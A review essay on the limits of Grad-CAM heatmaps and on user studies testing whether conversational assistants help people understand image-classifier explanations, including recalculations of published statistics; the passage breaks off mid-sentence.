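The program multiplies each feature map of a late convolutional layer by a single weight for the class and adds the results. It then sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the small grid to cover the photograph.

**Boundaries.** The map does not show:

- which property of a region mattered, such as its colour, texture or shape
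- what the classifier would do if a region changed
- why it chose this class over another
- what counted against the class
- whether the label is correct
- what the classifier relies on in other photographs
- how warm anything in the photograph is
- for some networks, whether the classifier used a highlighted region at all

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that heatmaps for bird classifiers usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they reveal little about the markings that identify it. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods in the Grad-CAM family produce nearly identical maps for different classes. People can also mistake a convincing map for evidence that the label is right. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies with heatmaps, describes an experiment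 in which well-placed, easily interpreted maps led participants to agree with the AI whether or not it was correct.

The last boundary is the least intuitive. Suppose a feature map has a score of 4 in both the top and the bottom half of the picture, but the later layers of the network read only the top half. The gradient is then 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM averages the two and applies the result to the whole map, so both halves look equally important. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient would avoid this:

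$$\frac{1+0}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1\times4\\0\times4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built such a network by blocking the connections through which the bottom 24% of the image could influence the decision. They trained it on ordinary photographs, then tested Grad-CAM on pictures with one animal in the unblocked part and another of the same species in the blocked part. On average, the blocked strip had about 22% of the map's strength, measured as a ratio of vector lengths. An evenly coloured map would have scored 49% on this measure and a correct one zero. HiResCAM, which multiplies cell by cell, scored zero, but it also blanked out much of the area that could influence the decision.

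This error depends on the classifier. Many newer convolutional networks average each feature map just before the final decision, which gives every cell in that map the same gradient. Grad-CAM then loses nothing by averaging the gradients. Developers would therefore have to tailor the entry to the classifier as well as the method.

### Two questions about the cat

Suppose a user sees the photograph labelled "Siamese cat", with red over the face, and asks, "So it wouldn't recognise the cat without the face?" The user is asking about the effect of a change, which the map does not show. The assistant might reply, "The map shows where the classifier found evidence in this photograph. Grad-CAM made it without hiding any part of the image, so it doesn't show what would happen without the face." The assistant would then blur the face, run the classifier again and report the result.

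A second user asks, "So the face is what makes it Siamese and not Egyptian?" This user wants a comparison, but Grad-CAM calculated the map from the "Siamese cat" score alone. The assistant should explain this and offer a map that compares the classes. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM can explain any output that has a gradient, so a program can apply it to the difference between the two class scores.

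For example, one feature map might respond to cat faces, with a score of 4 on the face, and another to dark fur, with a score of 2 on the tail. Suppose the weights for these maps are 1 and 0.5 for "Siamese cat", and 1 and −0.5 for "Egyptian cat". Subtracting the second pair from the first gives comparison weights of 0 for the face map and 1 for the fur map.

| Region | Map for "Siamese cat" | Map for "Egyptian cat" | Map for the difference |
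|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Tail | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The face is the reddest area in both ordinary maps, but only the tail favours "Siamese" over "Egyptian". The new map shares most of the old one's boundaries, and its faithfulness needs a separate check. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* proposes removing the highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and tracking the gap between the two classes' probabilities. If the map is right, removing the tail should narrow the gap quickly.

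### Before the result can carry over to heatmaps

The boundaries would first have to cover the mistakes people actually make with heatmaps, such as the body heat mistake. Interviews like those about Alex, but with heatmaps instead of charts, would show which assumptions people use to fill the gaps.

The assistant's judgement of which conclusions an explanation supports also needs its own test with photographs, where users may ask about "the bit on the left" or call a patch of fur an ear. Researchers should measure how often the assistant misses an unsupported conclusion and how often it wrongly warns about a sound one, since false warnings could teach people to distrust maps they had read correctly.

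For photographs, the explanation offered in the fourth step may need its own warning, because the result of hiding a cat's face depends on how the program hides it.

An experiment with people should then include the missing condition, an assistant that offers the right explanation without scope warnings, and give every group the same instructions. Half of the test questions should be answerable, so that ticking "cannot tell" every time scores no better than 50%. Some of the unanswerable questions should concern limits the assistant never mentioned, and some of the maps should look convincing even though the classifier is wrong. The experiment should also cover more than one kind of heatmap. In one task described in the review of user studies, participants had to say whether an AI had relied on a flaw in its data. One explanation method helped them considerably, while two others made them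 worse at the task because the maps highlighted too little or too much.

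## Experiments on whether conversation helps people understand image explanations

Explanation Navigator's experiment used credit records. The main evidence for photographs comes from two experiments by the research group in Singapore, which compared talking about an explanation with reading about it. In the expert study, half of the 120 participants talked to a hidden expert and half read. In the EMCEE study, 60 participants talked to EMCEE, talked to LLaVA-1.5 without EMCEE's extra training, or read. In both experiments, the people who talked improved more than the readers at picking the most accurate of three classifiers. The advantage was about half a question on a five-question test with the expert and about one question with EMCEE. However, people can pass this test without understanding how the explanation works.

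### The procedure

Participants in both experiments worked remotely on a website, dealt with one explanation method throughout, and went through the same steps:

1. They answered five questions in which they picked one of three classifiers on the basis of its explanations. This is the model-selection task.
2. They answered 13 rating questions about the explanations.
3. They either had a conversation about another photograph and its explanation, or read about it for 15 minutes.
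4. They repeated the five questions and the ratings.

The expert study was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure the benefit of conversation before anyone built a chatbot, and to collect conversations that could help train one. To keep the answers consistent, the experts built up a store of questions and replies, starting with a pilot test on six people. When a participant asked something new, the experts added their answer to the store and reused it if the question came up again.

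In the EMCEE study, the readers had a 15-minute timer instead of a chat box and could not continue until it reached zero. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 minutes to match the average length of the conversations with the two chatbots.

With three groups and four explanation methods, the EMCEE study had 12 combinations and only five people in each.

### The model-selection task

Each question in the task shows a photograph, such as one of a goldfish or a Siberian husky, with the output of three classifiers. All three give the photograph the same label, so only their explanations differ. The classifiers are a Swin Transformer, VGG-16 and AlexNet, which correctly label 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% of images, respectively, on a standard test with 1,000 categories. The Swin Transformer is therefore always the right answer, although the order of the choices varies between participants.

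Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate classifier doesn't always have a more sensible heatmap, so they selected photographs for which it did. They considered a heatmap more sensible if it highlighted more of the class's distinguishing features and avoided the background. For a fish, a heatmap that covers the head and tail is better than one that covers only the head, because a classifier that uses both should still recognise the fish when something hides its head.

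Someone who guesses gets a third of the questions right on average, or 1.67 out of five. About one guesser in five gets at least three right.

### Accuracy with a hidden expert

The table gives the average share of the five questions that participants in the expert study answered correctly.

| Explanation method | Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Expert | 0.38 | 0.53 | +0.15 |
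| LIME | Reading | 0.37 | 0.40 | +0.03 |
| Grad-CAM | Expert | 0.82 | 0.92 | +0.10 |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 0.81 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

Net of the readers' change, the expert group gained 0.12 with both explanation methods, or 0.6 of a question. Grad-CAM participants had little room to improve further, since they already had about four of the five questions right before the conversation, and the expert group's errors fell from 18% to 8%. LIME participants had much more room to improve, as they began only slightly above chance and still got almost half of the questions wrong after talking to an expert.

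The difference between talking and reading is unlikely to be due to chance. If the readers' changes varied as much from person to person as those of the expert groups, a net gain of 0.12 with 60 people in each condition would give a p-value of roughly 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues may not have assigned participants to talking or reading at random. The version of their paper posted in September 2023 describes only 60 participants, all of whom talked to an expert. The August 2024 version has 120 participants, and its expert groups have the same accuracy scores as those 60, so the researchers seem to have added the readers later. Talkers and readers had nearly identical scores at the start, which makes this less worrying, but they may have differed in other ways, such as familiarity with chatbots. The EMCEE study assigned its participants to the three groups at random.

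### Accuracy with EMCEE

In the EMCEE study, five people answered five questions for each combination of group and method, so each score is based on only 25 answers, and a single answer changes it by 0.04.

| Explanation method | Reading: before → after | LLaVA-1.5: before → after | EMCEE: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 0.92 |
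| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.20 → 0.44 |
| SHAP | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.80 |
| All four | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.46 → 0.67 |

Each group of 20 people gave 100 answers, so the last row converts directly to counts. The readers went from 45 correct answers to 47, the LLaVA-1.5 group from 46 to 54, and the EMCEE group from 46 to 67. EMCEE's net gain was 0.19 over reading, or just under one question per person, and 0.13 over LLaVA-1.5, or about two thirds of a question.

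The overall pattern is reasonably solid (p = 0.007 for the difference between the groups' changes), but the results for single explanation methods are not. For Grad-CAM, the five EMCEE users gained three correct answers, the LLaVA-1.5 users two and the readers one. The largest gain, eight answers for SHAP, came from only three of the five EMCEE users. The published average and standard deviation are possible only if these five had 0, 1, 2, 4 and 5 questions right before the conversation. Afterwards, one had 3 right, three had 4 and one had 5, so the two who started with 4 and 5 cannot have gained any answers between them. People with very low scores tend to do better on a second attempt anyway, though the readers' scores hardly moved.

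Before the conversation, participants did worse than chance with Integrated Gradients. The three groups together got 16 of 75 answers right, when guessing would give 25. Something about the pictures probably led people to choose the wrong classifier. After talking to EMCEE, five people got 11 of 25 right. This was a clear improvement on the 5 they got right before, but only about three more than guessing would give.

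EMCEE seems to have helped as much as the human experts did. Accuracy rose by 0.16 for LIME and 0.12 for Grad-CAM with EMCEE, compared with 0.15 and 0.10 with the experts. This is surprising because annotators judged about one in six of EMCEE's answers incorrect. The match may be a coincidence, since only ten people used EMCEE for these two methods. The test may also depend little on the things that the experts knew and EMCEE got wrong.

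### Passing without understanding

The task cannot distinguish a participant who knows what an attribution is from one who still believes that the red in a Grad-CAM map marks body heat. In the question about the husky, the second participant looks for the map that is red over the dog and blue over the background, because the dog should be warmer. This is likely to be the right answer, since the researchers picked photographs for which the best classifier has the most sensible map.

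The results for Grad-CAM suggest that many people used such a shortcut. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time before anyone had answered their questions. At that point they rated their own understanding at 4.17 on a scale where 4 means "average". The first version of the paper says that people still felt confused about how Grad-CAM works, although they did well on the task.

The instructions also encouraged the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as choosing the classifier that would be most accurate on new images, but in the questionnaire they told participants to choose the one "that you believe best explains its prediction". A natural way to follow that instruction is to pick the most convincing picture without judging accuracy.

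A conversation could still improve the score by teaching participants something about explanations that is useful elsewhere. A LIME picture is harder to read than a heatmap, and someone who has just learned that the yellow outlines mark the important patches can compare three such pictures more sensibly. The expert may also have mentioned that a reliable classifier uses several features of an animal and ignores the background, which is almost exactly the rule the researchers used to select the photographs. But participants had already seen the test, so they could also raise their scores by asking about whatever had puzzled them in it, which would not teach them anything about explanations that is useful elsewhere.

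The rule that sensible heatmaps come from accurate classifiers is unsafe outside the experiment, because a user who has learned it will misjudge a weak classifier whose maps happen to look sensible. A single heatmap cannot show whether a classifier is accurate, so for an arbitrary set of pictures the best answer would often be "cannot tell", which the task did not offer as an option.

Participants might also have chosen the correct network because its maps looked familiar. Each network's maps have a certain look, and the conversation was about the Swin Transformer, which was the correct answer to every question. But the readers also spent 15 minutes with a Swin Transformer explanation and barely improved, which is evidence against this.

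Finally, everyone given the same explanation method saw the same five photographs. The p-values therefore help judge whether the result would hold for other people viewing those photographs, but not whether it would hold for other photographs, especially ones chosen at random.

### Why the researchers chose this task

Zhang and colleagues point out that explanations do not always reflect how a classifier works or help people choose one. They wanted to test the user, not the explanation, so they hand-picked photographs whose explanations contained a usable answer. If they had drawn photographs at random, someone who read every map correctly could still have picked the wrong classifier, and the score would have combined the user's understanding with the usefulness of the explanations.

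This reasoning justifies excluding photographs with misleading maps, but not designing a test in which the right answer always matches the best-looking picture. The researchers could have added questions in which an attractive map belongs to the weaker classifier and something else on the screen reveals this, or questions about what a particular colour means.

They also considered having people make the same predictions as the classifier, a common test in studies of college admissions or the risk of reoffending. They rejected it because people can recognise a goldfish unaided, so a heatmap would make no difference. That objection applies to predicting what is in the photograph, but not to predicting what the classifier will say, especially when it is wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues had people predict the classifier's output with static heatmaps, and their participants were far from perfect,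 so there would have been room for a conversation to help.

In the expert study, people more often chose the classifier with the more sensible explanation after a conversation. The abstract of Zhang's doctoral thesis presents this result as proof that conversation improves people's comprehension of static explanations. The task doesn't show that directly, though better comprehension is one plausible cause.

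### What the readers had

Readers saw the same screen as the people who talked, but without the chat box. The screen had one photograph, one explanation and a few short paragraphs. Readers received no answers to their questions and no further text. The comparison shows that a conversation is better than spending more time with the same material, but the people who talked also received more information.

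The conversations added a modest amount of information. In the expert study, the average conversation had 27.4 turns of about 14 words each, or just under 400 words including the participant's questions, which would fit on one page. Neither experiment can show whether participants would have done as well by reading such a page.

Fifteen minutes is also a long time to look at one heatmap. The LLaVA-1.5 and EMCEE groups chose how to spend their time, while the readers had to wait for a timer. Boredom may have affected how carefully the readers did the second test, and probably affected how they rated the explanations.

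### The 13 ratings

The rating questions use a seven-point scale. One asks how well participants think they understand the explanations, with answers from "very poor" to "excellent". The others cover four topics:

- **Usefulness** (three questions), such as whether explanations would improve the participant's understanding of a classifier's predictions.
- **Ease of use** (three questions), one of which asks whether the explanations are confusing.
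- **Intention to use** (two questions): whether the participant would want explanations in future and recommend them to others.
- **Trust** (four questions) in the competence and dependability of the explanation method, in its future performance, and overall.

Usefulness, ease of use and intention come from the Technology Acceptance Model, a widely used theory of why people adopt new technology. The trust questions are about the explanation method, not the classifier, so someone could trust Grad-CAM because it showed that a classifier was unreliable.

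In the expert study, all the average ratings rose for people who had talked to an expert. Their rating of their own understanding rose from 4.03 to 5.30 for LIME and from 4.17 to 5.43 for Grad-CAM. Usefulness rose from 5.09 to 5.92 for LIME and from 5.49 to 6.12 for Grad-CAM, and trust rose from 4.15 to 4.92 for LIME and from 4.40 to 5.19 for Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues report that the readers' trust did not change and that their acceptance of the explanations declined.

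For the EMCEE study, this table averages the published scores over the four explanation methods:

| Rating (1 to 7) | Reading: before → after | LLaVA-1.5: before → after | EMCEE: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own understanding | 4.15 → 4.10 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 3.90 → 5.20 |
| Usefulness | 5.17 → 5.03 | 5.17 → 5.45 | 5.12 → 5.85 |
| Ease of use | 4.43 → 4.17 | 4.50 → 5.10 | 4.38 → 5.43 |
| Intention to use | 4.73 → 4.55 | 4.88 → 5.15 | 4.95 → 5.80 |
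| Trust | 4.05 → 4.08 | 4.14 → 4.44 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

After the conversation, EMCEE users gave higher ratings than LLaVA-1.5 users on every topic, while the readers' ratings stayed level or fell. The groups ranked in the same order on accuracy. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect real differences between the sessions, since the two chatbot groups had similar experiences apart from the quality of the answers.

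But people's sense of understanding grew faster than their scores. LLaVA-1.5 users rated their understanding 0.80 points higher after the conversation, while the readers' rating hardly changed. On the model-selection task, the same users answered an average of 0.4 more questions correctly, and the readers 0.1 more. About 28% of LLaVA-1.5's answers were incorrect, so some of the users' new confidence probably rested on false statements. People rated their understanding on a single question, and with five people per combination, one person moving up one step changes the average by 0.2.

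Zhang and colleagues suggest that trust rose because people understood the explanations better. The experiments did not test this, and people may also trust a method more because someone has answered their questions about it politely and fluently. The expert study also did not check whether the added trust was deserved, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Misplaced trust is a real possibility, since *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* found that conversations powered by a language model increased over-reliance.

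### Checking the statistics

Both papers compare the groups with an analysis of variance. This method produces an F-value, which is large when the differences between averages are large compared with the variation between individuals. Together with two numbers called degrees of freedom, the F-value determines the p-value, so anyone can check one against the other. When the comparison involves three groups, as in the EMCEE study, the calculation is short:

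$$p=\Big(1+\frac{2F}{d}\Big)^{-d/2}$$

Here d is the second degrees-of-freedom value, which equals the number of participants minus the number of combinations of group and explanation method. It is 120 − 4 = 116 for the expert study and 60 − 12 = 48 for the EMCEE study. The most important result of the EMCEE study, the difference in how much the groups' accuracy changed, has an F-value of 5.44. The formula gives p = 0.007 for this result, which matches the published value.

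Several other p-values do not match:

| Study | F-value | Published p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | F(1,116) = 11.3 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Expert | F(1,116) = 4.08 | below 0.001 | 0.046 |
| Expert | F(1,116) = 5.19 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| Expert | F(1,116) = 3.92 | 0.005 in one place, below 0.001 in another | 0.050 |
| EMCEE | F(2,48) = 3.79 | 0.04 | 0.030 |
| EMCEE | F(3,48) = 2.86 | 0.0046 | 0.047 |
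| EMCEE | F(3,48) = 3.83 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| EMCEE | F(3,48) = 2.84 | 0.004 | 0.048 |

Most of the errors make the evidence look stronger than it is, but two make it look weaker. The three F(3,48) tests compare the explanation methods, so they aren't evidence about whether conversation helps. In the expert study, one of the tests with an F-value of 3.92 compares talking and reading over time. The published averages imply an F-value of about 37, so 3.92 is probably a copying error and the difference is much clearer than the recalculated p-value suggests.

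The figures for the expert study come from the August 2024 version of Zhang and colleagues' paper. The *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* published the paper in May 2025, and its editors may have corrected some of the figures. The errors in the EMCEE study also appear in the version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 conference proceedings.

That version makes a more conspicuous mistake when it reports the difference between the groups' changes in understanding, intention to use and trust as F(1,116). With 60 people in three groups, the first number should be 2 and the second cannot be as high as 116. Both numbers fit the expert study instead, and the F-value for trust, 43.7, is identical to the one in the paper on that study.

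The published averages make it possible to tell which of these F-values are wrong. The test for a change over time and the test for a difference between the groups' changes both divide by the same measure of individual variation. That measure cancels out in their ratio, which for three groups of equal size depends only on the average change d in each group and the overall average change:

$$\frac{F_{\text{group}\times\text{time}}}{F_{\text{time}}}=\frac{\sum_g (d_g-\bar d)^2}{6\,\bar d^{\,2}}$$

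For accuracy, the changes are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.21, with an average of 0.103. The ratio is 0.294, and multiplying it by the published F-value for time, 18.48, gives 5.44. The same calculation for all six measures gives:

| Measure | Published F, time | Published F, group × time | Group × time implied by the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.48 | 5.44 | 5.44 |
| Own understanding | 30.56 | 10.16 | 10.16 |
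| Usefulness | 21.35 | 15.37 | 15.4 |
| Ease of use | 22.14 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Intention to use | 18.48 | 20.94 | 16.2 |
| Trust | 40.16 | 43.7 | 15.7 |

Four of the six measures agree almost perfectly. For understanding, only the degrees of freedom are wrong. For intention to use, the F-value for time is 18.48, the same as for accuracy, so someone may have copied it from there. A value of about 23.9 would fit the published 20.94. For trust, the correct figure for the difference between the groups should be near 15.7, not 43.7.

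With the right degrees of freedom, all six differences between the groups remain significant, and the differences in ratings all have p-values below 0.001. The mistakes therefore do not change the finding that people who talked to EMCEE improved more than the others, but they make the published F-value for trust unreliable for comparing the size of the effect with other studies.

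## Separating the effect of dialogue from extra information and misplaced trust

In the two Singapore experiments, the participants who had a conversation received extra facts, chose which facts to get, and read them in fluent replies. Any of these differences could explain their gains over the participants who only read.

A fair test of dialogue would give every group the same facts and vary only how people get them. It would include cases in which the classifier or the explanation is wrong, because otherwise users who have become more gullible look the same as users who have learned something. It would also test people without the assistant, since they can look up an answer without understanding it. No published study of image classifiers seems to meet all these conditions, but some studies using tabular data come closer.

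### The same explanations, chosen or all at once

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) gave two groups identical explanations of a program that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One group received a report containing all the explanations. The other group saw them in a chat window by picking questions from a list, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, but could not type their own questions.

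Participants first judged ten people's incomes by intuition. They then studied ten cases with explanations, and after each one predicted the program's output for a slightly altered case. Finally, they returned to the first ten people and predicted the program's output for each, without any help.

The group that picked its questions did better on the final test. The published test statistic, U = 998, is the number of pairs in which a reader of the report outscored someone who had picked questions. That is about 35% of the 2,862 possible pairs (54 × 53), so the question group scored higher in about 65%. If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.55 standard deviations. The published p-value of 0.004 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the expected direction. The two-sided value is about 0.007, which is still strong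 evidence.

Self-rated understanding and confidence did not differ significantly, so a study that relied on ratings would have missed the effect. Participants were also poor judges of what helped them. Those who asked more questions about single attributes tended to score higher (r = 0.51), but the strongest and weakest participants both rated the answers about changing one attribute as the least useful. The correlation doesn't show that these questions caused the learning, since keen participants may both ask more and learn more.

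Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, participants who justified their final predictions with "Work Life Balance", a random attribute that the explanations always listed as least important. Excluding them removes inattentive people, but also people who read the explanations and learned nothing from them. If one format had more people of the second kind, the exclusions would distort the comparison between formats.

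Extra information can't explain the result, because both groups had the same explanations available. The dialogue may have worked better because choosing a question makes people think harder, or because the long report overwhelmed its readers. If the report was the problem, a shorter or better-paced text might work as well as the dialogue.

### A chatbot against written answers

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a written list of questions and answers. They deliberately used little data to train a model that predicts hourly bike rentals, so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. All 42 participants saw the model's predictions and a plot of how each feature contributed. Some could question a chatbot based on an OpenAI language model, while the others could open the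 written list. The list covered common questions from a pretest and the topics the chatbot was designed to handle.

After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants made new predictions and took a quiz about the model, without the chatbot or the list.

| Measure | Chatbot | Written answers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals (lower is better) | 100.7 | 97.9 | 0.64 |
| Correct answers on how the model works | 50% | 47% | 0.63 |
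| Correct answers on where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 0.55 |

The model's average error was 120.6, so participants improved on its predictions. They also scored above the 20% and 17% expected from guessing on the quiz. But the form of help made no measurable difference, even though the chatbot, unlike the list, could query the model.

Kruschel and colleagues write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change this result substantially, but the data don't justify that confidence. Assuming about 21 people per group, the true difference in understanding could plausibly lie between 0.45 standard deviations in favour of the list and 0.75 in favour of the chatbot. That range includes an advantage as large as the one in the income study. Participants also made only modest use of the help. Because every participant had access to one kind of help, the experiment can't show whether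 either kind was better than none. The planned full study will add a group without help.

### A richer picture instead of a conversation

A better static explanation may provide much of what users would otherwise have to ask for. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided photographs into 49 patches and searched for small regions that preserved at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. About 80% of the photographs had such a region covering no more than a fifth of the picture. Photographs had about two such regions on average, even when regions could not overlap. A single heatmap doesn't show that either region alone would preserve that confidence.

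Their alternative, the structured attention graph, displays up to three of these regions. Below each one, it shows how removing patches one at a time changes the classifier's confidence. In a graph for a goldfinch, for example, a user can see which patch's removal lowers confidence the most.

Sixty engineering students, divided into three groups, each answered ten questions. For each question, they saw two partly hidden versions of a photograph and chose the one they expected the classifier to give higher confidence. Guessing would give 5 correct answers on average. Students with the graph averaged 8.6, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM and 5.4 for those with I-GOS, another heatmap method.

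The graph was partly interactive, because clicking on an answer highlighted the relevant parts. To separate the effects of the graph and the clicking, Shitole and colleagues tested 40 more people. Half saw the graph but could not click, and half could click but saw only the top row of regions. Both groups did significantly worse than people with the complete version, but those who saw the graph without clicking still did significantly better than people with either heatmap (p ≤ 0.0012). The graph's extra information therefore helped on its own, and the interaction helped further.

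The test suited the graph, which stayed on the screen while participants answered and showed the classifier's confidence for partly hidden versions of the same photograph. Participants may have looked up much of the answer in the graph without learning anything they could apply to another photograph. Similarly, if people using an assistant that hides regions and reruns the classifier do better than people with a single heatmap, the reason may be the additional results, which a static picture could also display.

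### Two small comparisons with a dashboard

Two studies from 2026 compared the Explainability Assistant, a tool-calling system, with a dashboard where users open explanations themselves through tabs, plots and sliders. Both interfaces gave access to the same model and explanation methods.

In *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026), three specialists with 10 to 20 years in the energy sector answered questions about a model that predicts an office building's electricity use from temperatures and past consumption. Each answered five questions with the dashboard and five with the assistant. Together they got 14 of 15 right (93%) with the dashboard and all 15 with the assistant. All three preferred the assistant, but they had used the dashboard first, so they already knew the kind of question when they used the assistant.

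Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, varied the order in which participants used a dashboard and a conversational assistant. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds to examine a classifier that predicts heart disease from a table of patient data, but excluded five whose responses suggested they had used AI improperly or taken part only for the money. The remaining five typically rated the assistant two points higher than the dashboard, on a five-point scale, for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding. The median ratings for trust and future use were the same for both.

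The three participants interviewed wanted a tool combining both interfaces. Barbu and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which people without machine-learning expertise generally preferred conversation. Five participants are too few to overturn those studies, but their answers suggest what each interface does well. Asked which feature contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the two rankings appeared side by side.

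The assistant, unlike the dashboard, also caused confusion about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe that model, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model running the chat. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the classifier's reliability by how well the assistant writes.

The language model in the healthcare study was not given the results of the explanation methods, so it could not misreport them or add a persuasive interpretation. It chose which programs to run and described its plan, and the software then displayed the results in fixed templates. The study therefore tested a conversational way of requesting explanations more than explanations written by a language model.

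### Over-reliance on wrong advice

People can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice. An experiment can measure both errors only if the system is sometimes wrong and people can disagree with it.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* reports a study in which 306 people decided whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants judged each of ten applicants before seeing an AI system's advice, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for seven applicants and wrong for three. One group saw only the advice. Another also had a dashboard with five explanation methods, and the rest could get the same explanations through a chat. Two chats offered preset choices, and the third, powered by GPT-4, accepted free text. The table leaves out one preset chat, which steered people towards the features behind their first answer and had similar results.

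| Result | Advice only | Dashboard | Preset chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final answers that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Correct advice rejected, out of 7 (calculated) | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
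| Wrong advice accepted, out of 3 (calculated) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The last two rows follow from the first two, because each decision has only two possible answers. Compared with people who saw only the advice, GPT-4 users rejected about 0.8 fewer correct recommendations but accepted about 0.7 more wrong ones. These changes almost cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Someone who always followed the advice would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average. The explanations made people follow the system more often without helping them notice its errors.

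GPT-4 users were significantly less likely than dashboard users to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice, while preset-chat users did not differ significantly from dashboard users. This suggests that the fluent language or the open conversation, rather than the question-and-answer format itself, increased over-reliance. GPT-4 users also did worst at identifying the features the system relied on. Haste is an unlikely explanation, since they took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for dashboard users. Some treated the chatbot as a second adviser, asking it directly whether it considered an applicant creditworthy.

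The researchers added the GPT-4 group after the other four, and their preregistered plan did not include it. Its participants may therefore have differed from those in the other groups. The researchers also based their measure of each person's tendency to resist wrong advice on three decisions at most.

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same finding with 57 people who checked alerts about attacks on drones, but its averages, standard deviations and test statistics for reliance are identical to those in the loan study. Two experiments with different people and tasks would not produce such a match, so the drone study does not count as independent evidence.

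### When a rise in trust is an improvement

In the loan study, GPT-4 users accepted more wrong advice than dashboard users but reported slightly less trust, so trust ratings would not have revealed the problem. The difference in trust was not significant. Across all groups, people who trusted the system more were somewhat more likely to switch to correct advice (r = 0.15) and somewhat less likely to resist wrong advice (r = −0.20). Trust was not significantly related to accuracy in cases where people first disagreed with the system.

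A rise in trust is useful only if it depends on whether the explanation deserves it. Suppose a conversation raises people's trust in sound heatmaps from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. If their trust in misleading heatmaps also rises, from 4.1 to 4.9, the conversation has mainly made them more credulous, but if that trust falls to 3.0, they have learned to tell the two apart. The experiments in Singapore used only sensible-looking explanations, so their higher trust ratings could reflect either outcome.

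Akula and colleagues measure justified trust only in the classifier. An experiment on heatmaps would need a similar measure for the heatmap, because a heatmap can deserve trust for revealing that the classifier is bad.

### Wrong labels and convincing explanations

Letting people experiment with a classifier does not necessarily help them catch its mistakes. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* with 18 machine-learning specialists and a classifier of bird photographs. The classifier compares patches of a photograph with patches of similar training images. Participants saw the best-matching patches and the classifier's label, which was wrong about half the time, and had to accept or reject the label. In the interactive version, they could also choose which patches the classifier should use and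 see whether its answer changed.

| Correct decisions | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Classifier right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Classifier wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

Over 1,400 decisions, interaction made almost no difference, but the published variation is consistent with anything from a loss of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Repeated sessions by the same people widen that range.

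The results of the interaction may have misled some participants. They correctly rejected a wrong label 52.6% of the time when the classifier kept it after they had redirected its attention, and 65.4% of the time when the classifier switched to the right label. The photographs in the two cases may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that the repeated answer persuaded people. People can easily mistake a stable answer for a correct one, so an assistant that blurs the background and reports that the label stays the same should add that the label may still be wrong.

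Written explanations bring a further risk. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays with a suggested finding, such as pneumonia, that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 X-rays with only the suggestion, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap as well, 20 with a written explanation as well, and 20 with all three.

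Text alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding the heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format overall. The heatmap may have given participants something to check the text against, but this is a guess.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. An explanation can be largely correct although the suggested finding is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The effect of an explanation depended on both:

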